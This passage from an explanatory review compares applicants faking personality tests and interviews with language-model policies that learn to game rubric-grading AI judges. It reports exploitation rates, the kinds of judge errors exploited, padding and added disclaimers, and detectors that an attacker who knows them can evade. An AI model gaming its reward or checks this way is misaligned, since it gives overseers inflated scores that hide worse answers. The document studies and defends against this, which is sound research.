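The sums run over every criterion for every test prompt. For each criterion, $w$ is its weight, $N$ is 1 if it is newly credited and 0 if not, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it and 0 if at least one accepts it.

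Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with a weight of 3. The exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. If a single panel member changes its verdict to "yes", the rate drops to zero. Because the rate counts only criteria that the whole panel rejects, Mahmoud and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds.

| Training judge | Subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
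|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 4.8% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Strong | Science | 5.5% | stayed at 19–28% |

At the first check the policy had trained for only 25 steps, so the starting rates of 39% and 63% probably reflect the weak judge's ordinary mistakes more than anything the policy had learned. The later rises of 26 percentage points in medicine and 12 in science are better evidence of learned gaming. With the strong judge, about a fifth of the new credit was false throughout, and there was no such rise.

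The rate probably rose partly because genuine improvements were running out, which left false credit as a larger share of a shrinking total. But the weak judge's scores kept rising until the end of training or very close to it, while the panel's scores leveled off, so undeserved points were also increasing.

In the medical run with the weak judge, the policy improved at first and then slipped, but the training score alone would have given no reason to stop. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and was 0.36 at step 450. Scores on HealthBench, where a different model did the judging, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The run with the strong judge ended at 0.316 on HealthBench.

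Larger models behaved in much the same way. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model, which had 7 billion in the main runs. Both started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points. The panel scored them higher than the smaller model, so they were better at the task, but a similar share of their new credit was false. Among applicants, greater ability goes with slightly more inflated scores. These runs show no such difference between model sizes, though one run per size could easily miss a small one.

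### How the judges went wrong

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge accepted a criterion that the whole panel rejected. For each one, they gave GPT-5.4 the criterion and all the judges' explanations, and had it describe in one sentence what the training judge had overlooked, without mentioning the subject matter. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into types. The examples below are invented and again concern advice on saving electricity.

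| Type of error | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that gets false credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial: the answer meets only some of the requirements | 36.0% | Names the biggest consumer of electricity and its running cost | Names the water heater, without a cost |
| Implied: the judge fills in something the answer leaves out | 34.6% | Explains why LED bulbs save money | Recommends LED bulbs |
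| Imprecise: the answer is related to the criterion but doesn't make the required point | 29.4% | States that heating water uses more electricity than lighting | Discusses both water heating and lighting |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training or between subjects. The policy apparently earned more false credit of the same kinds rather than progressing from crude tricks to subtle ones. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors come from the general difficulty of checking rubrics, not from a particular model's blind spots. However, language models both described and sorted the errors, and they may have shared a tendency to describe different mistakes in similar terms.

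### Stretching and inventing

Much of the gaming by both students and policies consisted of getting full credit for something that was only partly there. Students reported more exaggeration than invention, and the policies got false credit for answers that partly met a criterion or stayed close to its topic.

The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the students described their own tactics, while the error types describe what a judge overlooked. A partial answer may be the best the policy could do rather than a tactic. If a policy made up a statistic that a criterion asked for and the panel believed it, the case would appear in neither the exploitation rate nor the table of errors. The results therefore can't show that policies invent less than they exaggerate.

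There is some reason to expect that language models wouldn't hold back from inventing as applicants do. Among the 85 students who reported on a real interview, those who invented more of their answers ("extensive image creation") were more likely to get a second interview or a job offer. For a typical first-round candidate, Levashina and Campion estimated the chance of success at 31% with no such faking and 77% with a little. They warn that these estimates might change if the analysis accounted for other influences, and Melchers and colleagues describe the effect of faking on interview ratings as mixed. But if inventing does help, something other than its effect on their chances, perhaps conscience or fear of discovery, must explain why the students did relatively little of it. Nothing similar restrains a model in training, which suggests that it would invent as readily as it exaggerates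 wherever the judge can't tell the difference and the model can produce a convincing invention.

### Why the percentages don't compare

The 32% figure for US applicants is a share of people, while the 65% from the medical run is a share of newly credited points, all earned by a single policy. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that models game their scores twice as often as people.

The share of applicants who fake can be very different from the share of answers they fake. If 100 applicants each answer 50 questions and exaggerate on one, 100% of the applicants fake, but only 2% of the answers are faked. Similarly, the same exploitation rate can mean different shares of gamed answers. Suppose a policy gains two equally weighted criteria on each of 300 prompts, and half of this credit is false, so the exploitation rate is 50%. Gaming affects all the answers if each has one false credit,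 but only half of them if the false credits come in pairs. The rate also leaves out everything the judge had already credited at the previous check, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the policy's total score was false.

Subtracting the panel's score from the training score for the same answers, then dividing by the standard deviation, would give a measure closer to the human ones, in the same units as *d*. It would still differ because psychologists change the situation and keep the scoring key, whereas this measure keeps the answers and changes the judge.

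The nearest equivalent to the share of people who fake is the share of training runs in which the policy learns to exploit the judge. The exploitation rate rose in all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, including those with the two larger policies. In Jinyan Su's case, the policy found the weakness in GPT-4o's grading in only one of 12 runs. These counts are too small and the setups too different to support a general rate, but they suggest that how often models game their scores depends heavily on how easy the judge's mistakes are to find. The weak judge credited half-met criteria from the beginning, while the policy in Su's run had to find a particular style of formatting by chance.

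## What gaming does to the meaning of a score

Inflated scores need not be a problem for an employer as long as the best applicants still score highest. Psychologists usually check this by measuring a test's validity, which here means the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. Psychologists have disagreed for more than 30 years about whether faking lowers validity.

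### Does faking lower validity?

Hough and colleagues (1990) compared people whose answers looked accurate with people whose answers looked too good to be true. Validity differed significantly between the two groups in less than a third of the comparisons, according to *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts* (Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, 2007). Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1993) pooled studies of integrity tests, which employers use to screen out people likely to steal or break rules. *Tell me sweet little lies* (Buehl, Melchers and colleagues) notes that they found slightly higher validity among applicants than among employees, who have less reason to fake. Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996) also argued that tests remain valid when people fake.

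Morgeson and colleagues' paper records a discussion among five former editors of the field's two main journals, who disagreed about whether faking affects validity. Michael Campion had found 18 studies of the question, eight reporting that it did and ten that it didn't. John Hollenbeck thought it didn't, because faking mostly adds about the same amount to everyone's score and so hardly changes the ranking. He also suspected that some of the eight studies that found an effect relied on a weak comparison, in which the correlation is statistically significant in one group but not in the other. With 100 people in each group, a correlation of 0.20 is just significant and one of 0.19 is not, though the two are practically the same.

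Most of the editors worried more about low validity than about faking. In the meta-analyses that Campion reviewed, the median correlation with job performance, before statistical corrections, was 0.10 for personality tests and 0.20 for tests of cognitive ability. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variance in performance, so there is little validity for faking to reduce.

Newer evidence mostly supports the pessimists. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025) pooled 215 validity results from high-stakes settings such as hiring and 20 from low-stakes settings such as assessments of current employees. Average validity was 0.13 when the stakes were high and 0.17 when they were low. In a narrower comparison of matched studies, it was 0.12 and 0.27. If an employer hires the top 10% of scorers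 and scores follow a bell curve, hires perform 0.47 standard deviations above the average applicant when validity is 0.27, but only 0.21 above when it is 0.12.

Loy and colleagues attribute the difference to faking, but other causes may contribute. Researchers typically collect employees' test scores and performance ratings at about the same time, but applicants' ratings come later, when both the person and the job may have changed. In their review *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025) conclude that meta-analyses support a decline in validity but that the tests remain useful for prediction. They also call for larger studies that test real applicants twice.

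### Same validity, different people hired

Faking can change who gets the job even when validity hardly changes. Morgeson and colleagues cite two studies that found this, including Rosse and colleagues (1998), and add that the problem grows when an employer hires only a few people from the top of the list.

A simple model shows how both can be true. Let an applicant's score $X$ be the sum of their true standing on a trait and some inflation:

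$$X = T + I$$

Suppose the trait $T$ and the inflation $I$ are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The average inflation doesn't affect the ranking. The variances add up to 1.25, so the correlation between the score and the trait is $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 0.89. A test with a validity of 0.20 among honest applicants would then have a validity of 0.18, and researchers would need tens of thousands of people to detect the difference reliably.

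The list of people hired changes much more:

| Share of applicants hired | Hires who would have missed out if nobody had faked |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 47% |

The model also gives the share of a successful candidate's advantage that is inflation. For any score above the average, the expected share is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(I)}{\text{Var}(T)+\text{Var}(I)} = \frac{0.25}{1.25} = 20\%$$

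If the employer hires the top 10%, the successful candidates score 1.96 points above the average applicant, of which 1.57 points are real and 0.39 come from faking. Without faking, the hires' real advantage would have been 1.75 points. The employer loses little, particularly if the trait is only weakly related to performance, but an honest applicant just below the cutoff may miss out on the job. ITB Academic Tests suggests that universities may do better using personality tests to identify very low scorers than to rank the best applicants.

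In practice, inflation is probably correlated with true standing. Independent inflation would spread the scores out, but Hu and Connelly found slightly less spread when people took the test as applicants. One likely reason is that people with low true standing have more room to exaggerate. If the correlation between $T$ and $I$ is −0.25, the spread is the same as without faking, and inflation's share of the variance in scores falls from 20% to 12.5%.

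The model also gives a reason for caution about the gap in Loy and colleagues' matched studies. Independent inflation could reduce validity from 0.27 to 0.12 by itself only if it varied about twice as much as the trait. That would more than double the spread of scores, so faking of this simple kind can't be the whole explanation.

### When faking is a useful skill

Some psychologists argue that the ability to fake is itself worth hiring for, which would mean that score inflation isn't purely error. Hollenbeck gave the example of Disney, whose employees are supposed to be having a good day every day. Kevin Murphy, another of the editors, worried more about applicants who fail to give the socially expected answer than about those who fake, because the former may lack a skill the job needs.

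Tett and Simonet disagree, even for cases where faking improves prediction. In one of their examples, an employer uses a conscientiousness test to hire wedding planners, who must keep track of schedules, invitations and budgets. If ambitious or manipulative applicants inflate their scores more than others, a high score may reflect conscientiousness, ambition or manipulativeness. It may still predict performance, but the employer can no longer conclude that a high scorer is conscientious. Tett and Simonet consider a test valid only if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and a correlation with performance is not enough to establish that.

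A more radical view is that faking doesn't matter, because everyone manages their image all the time, on the job as much as on the test. Its main evidence comes from Hogan and colleagues, who found in 2007 that rejected applicants scored barely higher when they took the same test again six months later. But applicants who had already exaggerated as much as they dared the first time would also show little change.

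Buehl and colleagues tested whether faking can improve prediction. They asked 111 psychology students at a German university the same 20 questions in two interviews, one honest and one as an applicant, held at least ten days apart and in varying order. For the honest interview, a master's student met them in a department kitchen, used first names and promised confidentiality. For the applicant interview, the students dressed formally and met a faculty member in a conference room. They were to present themselves as ideal candidates for an attractive master's program, and the top 5% would get 50 euros. On a five-point scale, the average score was 3.20 in the honest interview and 3.62 in the applicant interview.

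| Correlation of the interview score with | Honest interview | Applicant interview |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Fellow students' ratings of academic performance | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Helpful behavior at the university, self-rated | 0.51 | 0.13 |

The students' honest interviews predicted helpfulness better than their applicant interviews did, but the applicant interviews were better at predicting academic performance. Buehl and colleagues suggest this is because faking an interview well takes abilities that also help with studying. Consistent with this, students whose scores improved more tended to have better grades, with a correlation of 0.31. Personality differences accounted for about 20% of the differences in scores in the honest interviews, compared with a statistically insignificant 5% in the applicant interviews.

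The evidence on grades is not very strong. When the researchers adjusted for differences in the two interviewers' behavior, the applicant interview's advantage in predicting grades just missed statistical significance. The correlation of 0.51 may be too high, because a student with a flattering self-image would score well both in an honest interview and on a self-rating. Even so, the study is a good reason to ask which outcome a score is supposed to predict before deciding whether faking has damaged it.

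### From hiring once to training for hundreds of steps

An employer chooses once from a fixed pool of applicants. In training, the 16 answers to a prompt are also a pool, but each update changes the policy that generates the next 16. How much of the winners' advantage comes from score inflation can therefore change during training.

Suppose the answers initially vary in quality and inflation as much as the applicants in the example, so that inflation makes up 20% of a winning answer's advantage. As the policy approaches the limit of its ability, its answers become more similar in quality. If the standard deviation of quality falls from 1 to 0.25 while that of inflation stays at 0.5, inflation's share rises to 80%. Once the answers no longer differ in quality, the share is 100%, and any further rise in the training score is inflation. The GRPO algorithm doesn't slow down as the answers become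 more similar, because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives small differences in score about as much influence as large ones. This account is an inference from the algorithm, but experiments on models fit it well.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments for *Rubric Dropout*, a paper that proposes randomly leaving out criteria during training as a remedy. In the runs without this remedy, they trained Qwen3 models on medical or science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, each model answered prompts from outside its training data. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much.

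In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept climbing to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In the science run, the reference score fell by about 22 points from its peak, to around 46%.

| Subject | Policy size (parameters) | Peak reference score | Average reference score, steps 400–600 | Average gap between the judges, steps 400–600 |
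|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 points |
| Medicine | 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 46.9 points |
| Medicine | 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.0 points |
| Science | 8 billion | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| Science | 4 billion | 63.2% | 41.6% | 46.6 points |
| Science | 1.7 billion | 50.3% | 34.4% | 48.1 points |

All six untreated runs declined after their peak. The smallest policies had the widest gaps, whereas higher-ability applicants inflate their scores slightly more than others. All six policies averaged over 92% on their own training prompts in steps 400–600, so a developer who looked only at that number would have seen a near-complete success.

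Yang and colleagues don't put much weight on the size of the gap, since one judge may just give higher scores than the other. They argue, much as Hollenbeck does about applicants, that a constant bias moves every score by the same amount, so it can't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. The stronger judge might still have begun to score the style the policy developed more harshly. But the late answers do look worse, consisting largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. In the science run, every late answer reached the maximum length, so some of the fall in scores there may come from answers that were cut off.

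Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already measured this rise and fall in 2023, in an older kind of training where a separate network learns to score answers. Yang and colleagues show that it also occurs with rubrics, on prompts the policy had never trained on.

Loy and colleagues advise employers to treat validity evidence from low-stakes settings as provisional, and the same caution applies to AI judges. Developers often choose a judge by checking its accuracy on answers from a model that has not yet trained against it, much as test publishers check a questionnaire on employees who have no reason to fake. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, GPT-4o-mini overrated the answers more and more as training continued, so a check at the start would have overestimated the judge's accuracy at the end.

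### A reliable judge with a lopsided rubric

Better judges don't solve the problem if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on their medical run with the strong judge, in which the training and reference scores had stayed close together. They compared the original and trained models' answers to 500 prompts. When their panel of three leading models graded the answers by the rubric, the trained model won on 85.8% of prompts. When the same panel compared the answers without seeing the rubric, the original model won on 78.4%.

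For the comparison without the rubric, the panel rated every answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the exercise on prompts from HealthBench, whose rubrics they had not used in training.

| Quality | Medical prompts, before training | Medical prompts, after | HealthBench, before training | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
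| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The policy's answers did become more complete, and the rubric score remained a reasonable measure of completeness, but it was no longer a good measure of overall quality. This resembles the result of Buehl and colleagues' interviews, where pressure to impress made the score a better guide to one outcome and a worse guide to another.

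A likely explanation is how the rubrics distribute weight. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

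During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group of criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add a standard disclaimer to almost any medical answer without knowing more about medicine. The average answer also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

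The drop in factual correctness seems to reflect longer answers more than less accurate ones. The panel's rating scale for correctness counted false claims, with five or more earning the lowest mark, so a longer answer could get a worse rating without being less accurate sentence by sentence. As answers to a given prompt met more of the presence criteria, they contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. A patient reading the longer answer would still meet more false statements. The panel was also instructed to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes, which is sensible but favored the original model's style.

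A stronger judge reduced the loss of quality. By one panel member's ratings, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in the medical run with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one. The science run with the strong judge came closest to parity, but the trained model still won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without the rubric.

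The evidence that the rubrics' imbalance caused the decline is only correlational. The smaller decline on HealthBench doesn't strengthen it. HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on errors and unwanted content, but the policy never trained on them, so their balance can't explain the difference. A proper test would be to retrain the same policy with more weight on errors and padding, which Mahmoud and colleagues propose but have not done.

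## Lie scales and corrected scores

An employer who knew which applicants had faked could discount their scores. The oldest way to try to identify them is to mix extra questions into the test. Filipkowski's *Impression Management across Applicant and Incumbent Contexts* (2012) dates the first such "lie detector" scale to 1942.

### How the scales work

Psychologists now usually call these sets of questions social desirability scales. The items describe admirable but rare behavior, such as "I don't gossip about other people's business" (Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott, 2021, *Are social desirability scales desirable?*). Almost everyone gossips now and then, so a person who agrees is probably not telling the truth. Someone who agrees with many such statements has probably exaggerated on the rest of the test too.

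The Marlowe-Crowne scale, from 1960, has 33 true-or-false items. *Measuring Faking Using the Overclaiming Instrument*, by Bing and Davison, quotes one of them: "Before voting I thoroughly investigate the qualifications of the candidates." The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, by the psychologist Paulhus, has 40 items. Half measure impression management, which is deliberate ("I never cover up my mistakes"), and the rest measure self-deception ("I always know why I like things"), which doesn't count as faking.

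An employer can reject everyone whose total is above a cutoff, or lower the other scores of people with a high total. Some test publishers supply an equation for the second option. A simple version is

$$X_{\text{corrected}} = X - b\,(S - \bar{S})$$

where $X$ is the personality score, $S$ is the person's total on the lie scale, $\bar{S}$ is the average total, and $b$ is the number of points to take off for each point above that average. Filipkowski cites a 2003 survey by Goffin and Christiansen, in which 56% of the 36 psychologists who replied used a personality test with a built-in scale for checking the honesty of the answers.

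### Honest people with high totals

On a lie scale, a person who really doesn't gossip gives the same answer as someone who gossips and lies about it. Psychologists have therefore argued for decades about whether these scales measure a style of answering or real virtues. Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss, in *Role of social desirability in personality testing for personnel selection* (1996), pooled the research and concluded that the scales partly reflect real differences in emotional stability and conscientiousness. Filipkowski gives the scales' correlations with these traits as 0.37 and 0.20, respectively.

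Agreeable people also get high lie-scale totals. Holden and Passey (2010), whom Filipkowski cites, tested students who had no reason to fake, and found that impression management correlated 0.48 with self-rated agreeableness and 0.28 with self-rated conscientiousness. Roommates' ratings of the students' personalities had little relation to the lie scales, so Holden and Passey concluded that the scales measure a general habit of describing oneself favorably, rather than virtue or faking. Bing and Davison, however, report that among people in jobs, lie-scale totals were related to personality even when close acquaintances did the rating.

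Lanz and colleagues looked at behavior instead. They pooled 41 samples, with 8,980 people who had filled in a social desirability scale and played economic games such as the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give to another. If people with high totals on the scale are mostly liars, they should give less than they claim, and the correlation between totals and generosity should be negative. If they are mostly virtuous, it should be positive. The correlation was 0.04. Lanz and colleagues think the scales measure a blend of lying and virtue, and advise against using them. Generosity in a game is only one of the virtues in the items, but a scale that clearly measured either lying or virtue should have correlated more strongly with it.

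Applicants can also fake the lie scales themselves. In a 2004 study by Pauls and Crost, which Filipkowski describes, students averaged 3.12 on impression management when they answered honestly and 5.37 when they tried to look good, a rise of more than two standard deviations. A working lie scale should show such a rise, because it can only detect liars if they score high on it. But an applicant who knows what the scale is for can admit to a little gossip and still exaggerate on every conscientiousness item. If the applicant's lie-scale total is below average, the correction formula even adds points to the exaggerated personality score.

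### What corrections do

In *Social desirability corrections in personality measurement*, Ellingson, Sackett and Hough (1999) used honest and faked scores from the same people. They corrected the faked scores with a social desirability scale, but the corrected scores were still far from the honest ones.

A correction can restore a group's average honest score while leaving individual scores wrong. In an invented example, two applicants both score 42 on conscientiousness, but one is honest and the other would have scored 34 without faking. Both score 16 on a lie scale that averages 8, and the correction subtracts half a point for each lie-scale point above average. Both end up with 38, the average of their honest scores, but the honest applicant has lost four points and the faker has kept four of the eight gained by faking. Schmitt and Oswald (2006) likewise say in *The impact of correlations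 for faking on the validity of noncognitive measures* that corrections seem to work for group averages but not for individuals.

Correcting scores with lie scales doesn't make them more valid either. Ones and colleagues found that removing the effect of social desirability barely changed the correlation between personality and job performance. Bing and Davison describe an experiment in which 208 students answered a personality test as if they were applying to a university they wanted to attend. Accounting for the students' lie-scale totals did not improve the prediction of their grades, but accounting for their answers to questions about things that don't exist did.

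Schmitt and Oswald simulated hiring to measure what an employer gains by removing suspected fakers altogether. They ran 2,304 hiring situations 1,000 times each, with 50 to 500 applicants and a test validity of 0.10, 0.20 or 0.40. The employer hired 10%, 20% or 50% of the applicants, after removing up to 30% for suspected faking. Schmitt and Oswald also varied how the faking measure correlated with the test and with job performance. Removing suspected fakers made very little difference to the average performance of those hired. The test's validity accounted for 59% of the variance in that average, and the share hired accounted for another 23%.

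For example, suppose an employer hires 100 of 1,000 applicants using a test with a validity of 0.20, and the lie scale is unrelated to the test. With no removals, the hires perform 0.351 standard deviations above the average applicant. If the employer first removes the 150 people with the highest lie-scale totals, it has to hire people with lower test scores to fill its 100 places. Their average advantage then drops to 0.335 if the lie scale is also unrelated to performance. If the scale correlates −0.10 with performance, the advantage rises to 0.363, because the people removed would have been slightly worse workers. Either way, the change is less than 0.02 standard deviations.

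For the 150 people removed, the difference is large. Schmitt and Oswald's simulation assumed that the faking measure was perfectly accurate, which they consider highly improbable. Stewart, Darnold and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring how response distortion of personality measures affects individuals*, found that common corrections missed people who had distorted their answers and eliminated others who hadn't. According to Filipkowski, some of their simulated selections kept 75% of the fakers, and some rejected 35% of the people who had answered honestly.

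The lie scale may still influence an employer who leaves the scores uncorrected. In a 2010 experiment that Filipkowski cites, 160 practitioners read the test profiles of two hypothetical candidates and judged the one with the higher social desirability score to be less sincere and less hirable.

### The case for keeping them

Michael Campion, one of the former journal editors in Morgeson and colleagues, counted 33 studies on detecting faking. Of these, 12 reported some success, 7 reported none, and 14 only proposed methods that might work. Robert Dipboye, another of the editors, thought that attempts to find fakers and adjust their scores had failed and might make prediction worse.

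Filipkowski's own results partly support penalizing impression management. In her sample, it had no significant relationship with weekly sales (a correlation of −0.07), although she had expected it to be a useful skill in sales, so that penalizing it would lose the employer good salespeople. Removing people with high totals or correcting their scores improved the performance of those selected. That fits the simulations, in which removal helps a little when the faking measure correlates negatively with performance.

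In another sample, people took the test once as employees and once as applicants, and the impression management scale could identify those who had raised their scores as applicants. They had averaged 13.9 on extraversion as employees and 19.2 as applicants. But the people classified as honest had already averaged 19.0 as employees, so they had almost no room to exaggerate. The scale may have been separating people who had something to gain by exaggerating from those who didn't.

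### How often a flag is right

A detector can be fairly accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a lie scale catches 60% of fakers and wrongly flags 10% of honest people. The table applies these rates to 1,000 applicants.

| | 30% of applicants fake | 5% of applicants fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakers flagged | 180 of 300 | 30 of 50 |
| Honest applicants flagged | 70 of 700 | 95 of 950 |
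| Share of flags that are right | 72% | 24% |

The scale is equally good in both columns. What changes is the base rate, meaning the share of applicants who fake. When fakers are rare, even a small error rate among the many honest applicants produces more flags than the fakers do. In general,

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{p\,c}{p\,c + (1-p)\,f}$$

where $p$ is the base rate, $c$ is the share of fakers caught, and $f$ is the share of honest people wrongly flagged. Computer scientists call the result the detector's precision, and they call $c$ its recall.

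If 30% to 50% of applicants raise their scores noticeably, as the retesting studies suggest, the left-hand column seems to describe hiring better. The right-hand column is probably more accurate for an employer who only wants to reject outright frauds.

### Penalties for length and style

In training, the counterpart of a corrected personality score is a reward with a penalty subtracted for a surface feature, such as length, heavy formatting or self-praise. Both corrections use the same arithmetic and have the same weakness. A length penalty takes as much off an answer that covers everything the user needs to know as it does off an equally long answer that is padded.

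Suppose a judge correctly gives 14/14 to a 300-word answer about saving electricity and 11/14 to a 100-word answer that leaves out the running cost of the water heater. To discourage padding, the developer subtracts 0.15 for every 100 words beyond the first 100. The better answer drops from 1.00 to 0.70, the worse one stays at 0.79, and training favors leaving out the running cost. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, where answers became longer and more complete, a length penalty would have discouraged the improvement as well as the padding. Penalizing self-praise should be safer, since self-praise accompanied poor answers in the CHERRL experiments.

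A penalty in the reward changes the policy's later answers as well as the current score, whereas a correction to a finished test changes only the score. The penalty might work well, even though it misjudges many individual answers, if the policy can drop padding more easily than content. It will do harm if content is easier to drop. This is an inference from how rewards work, and experiments on models would need to show which outcome occurs.

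### Changing the format and grading again

Unlike psychologists, researchers who study models can also rewrite an answer in a different format without changing its meaning and have the judge grade it again. If the score falls, part of the original score was due to the format.

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turned this into a detector. For each answer, their Evaluator Stress Test makes five versions with a changed format, for example with bullet points in place of paragraphs or with the headers removed. Length stays within 5% of the original. It also makes five versions that keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its key information. The test then compares how much the judge's score drops on average in each case:

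$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}}}$$

(The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero.) A high $G$ means the score depends more on format than on content. The test flags the answer if $G$ exceeds a threshold, which Akter and colleagues set using answers that people had labeled as gamed or not.

In one of their examples, the judge gave a clear summary 8.1 out of 10 and human raters gave it 7.9. Changing the format cost it 0.08 and changing the content cost it 0.15, so $G$ is 0.35. Another answer was repetitive but full of bullets and headers. The judge gave it 8.2 and the humans 5.1. Changing its format cost 0.31, while changing its content raised the score by 0.12. (Taken literally, those numbers give a $G$ of 1.6, although the ratio is supposed to stay between 0 and 1. Counting the negative drop as zero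 would give 1.)

Akter and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama 3, an open model, on four kinds of task: summarizing, following instructions, refusing unsafe requests and answering questions at length. GPT-4 or the larger Llama model served as judge. Three people labeled 1,200 pairs of responses for gaming. The full detector combines the format test with checks on whether the judge still agrees with human raters and whether the reasoning is valid. It caught 78.6% of the gamed responses, and 74.2% of its flags were right. These headline figures match those for summarizing with GPT-4 as judge, the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. The detector performed similarly in the other seven, where it caught 74% to 77% of the gamed responses and 70% to 73% of its flags were right.

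A detector that used only length scored 0.53 on a combined measure of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1. One that used formatting features scored 0.57, and the full detector scored 0.73. Padding was common among the gamed responses, some of which were 40% longer without containing more information, but length alone evidently could not separate them from responses that had a reason to be long. The study did not test a corrected reward, so this detection result is its closest test of the problem with length penalties.

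The format test can also mislead. A faithful paraphrase of a good answer should score about the same as the original, so $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ may be small for good answers as well as bad ones. A modest, harmless benefit from clear formatting could then produce a high $G$.

The share of flags that are right also depends on the base rate. About 17% of the responses were gamed, and the detector wrongly flagged 6.2% of the rest. If only 2% were gamed, as might be the case early in training, just 21% of the flags would be right at the same error rates. A stricter version, using only rewrites very close in meaning to the original, halves the false alarm rate to 3.1% but catches less of the gaming (71.3%). At a base rate of 2%, about 32% of its flags would be right.

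Akter and colleagues also used the flags during training. When the detector found gaming, they could switch judges at random, filter the training data or penalize formatting, and human raters' preference for the resulting answers rose by 8.3 percentage points. Penalizing formatting only after a flag should harm useful formatting less than a blanket penalty. But when any detector feeds into the reward, training also rewards the policy for avoiding flags. The detector's precision fell to 65.9% in tests where an attacker with full knowledge of it tried to evade it.

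The same team had already tested countermeasures based on a detector in video games and simulated robots. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) cut the frequency of hacking by up to 54.6% under controlled conditions, but performance fell by 9.1%. They expect the trade-off to be harder to manage in practice, because false alarms are harmful and the systems being trained adapt to the countermeasures.

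## Trap questions, response times and training logs

Someone who truthfully says they never gossip scores the same on a lie scale as someone who lies about it. Questions about things that don't exist avoid this problem, because nobody can truthfully claim experience of them. Psychologists call these questions bogus items and hide them among ordinary ones.

### A form, a technique and an approach that don't exist

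In *They Don't Do It Often, But They Do It Well* (2009), Levashina, Morgeson and Campion put three bogus items into an 88-item life-history questionnaire completed by 17,368 applicants for entry-level professional jobs with the US government. The items asked how much applicants had used "Form INTL-453" to request information about a foreign country, the "Wentzel Technique" to solve a budget problem, and "Johnson's Dyadic Approach" to avoid conflict in teams. Five experts reviewed the items, and an internet search found no real meaning for the names. Any answer above the bottom of the five-point scale counted as a claim of experience. Applicants knew that the employer might verify their answers and could reject or dismiss them for lying, but they didn't know that some questions were bogus.

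Twenty-four percent of applicants claimed at least one item, and 1% claimed all three. Only 2% said they had used the form, compared with 9% for the technique and 21% for the approach. Levashina and colleagues suggest that people fake less when an answer is easy to check, and how often someone has used a particular government form is easier to check than how much they have used an approach. But vague items are also easier to claim in good faith. Someone who settles team conflicts by talking to two people at a time might think this is what Johnson recommends.

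To rule out carelessness, the researchers read a random sample of 50 responses from people who said they used the Wentzel Technique often or very often. The item required written details, but 44% left the space blank, even though they had supplied details for genuine items on the same page. Another 14% indicated that they didn't know the technique, including one who wrote "Don't know what the technique is, but have most likely used it often". Most of the others gave vague answers about managing funds or allocating resources. Levashina and colleagues conclude that the claims were probably intentional. The blanks support that, though the applicant quoted here seems to have been guessing openly.

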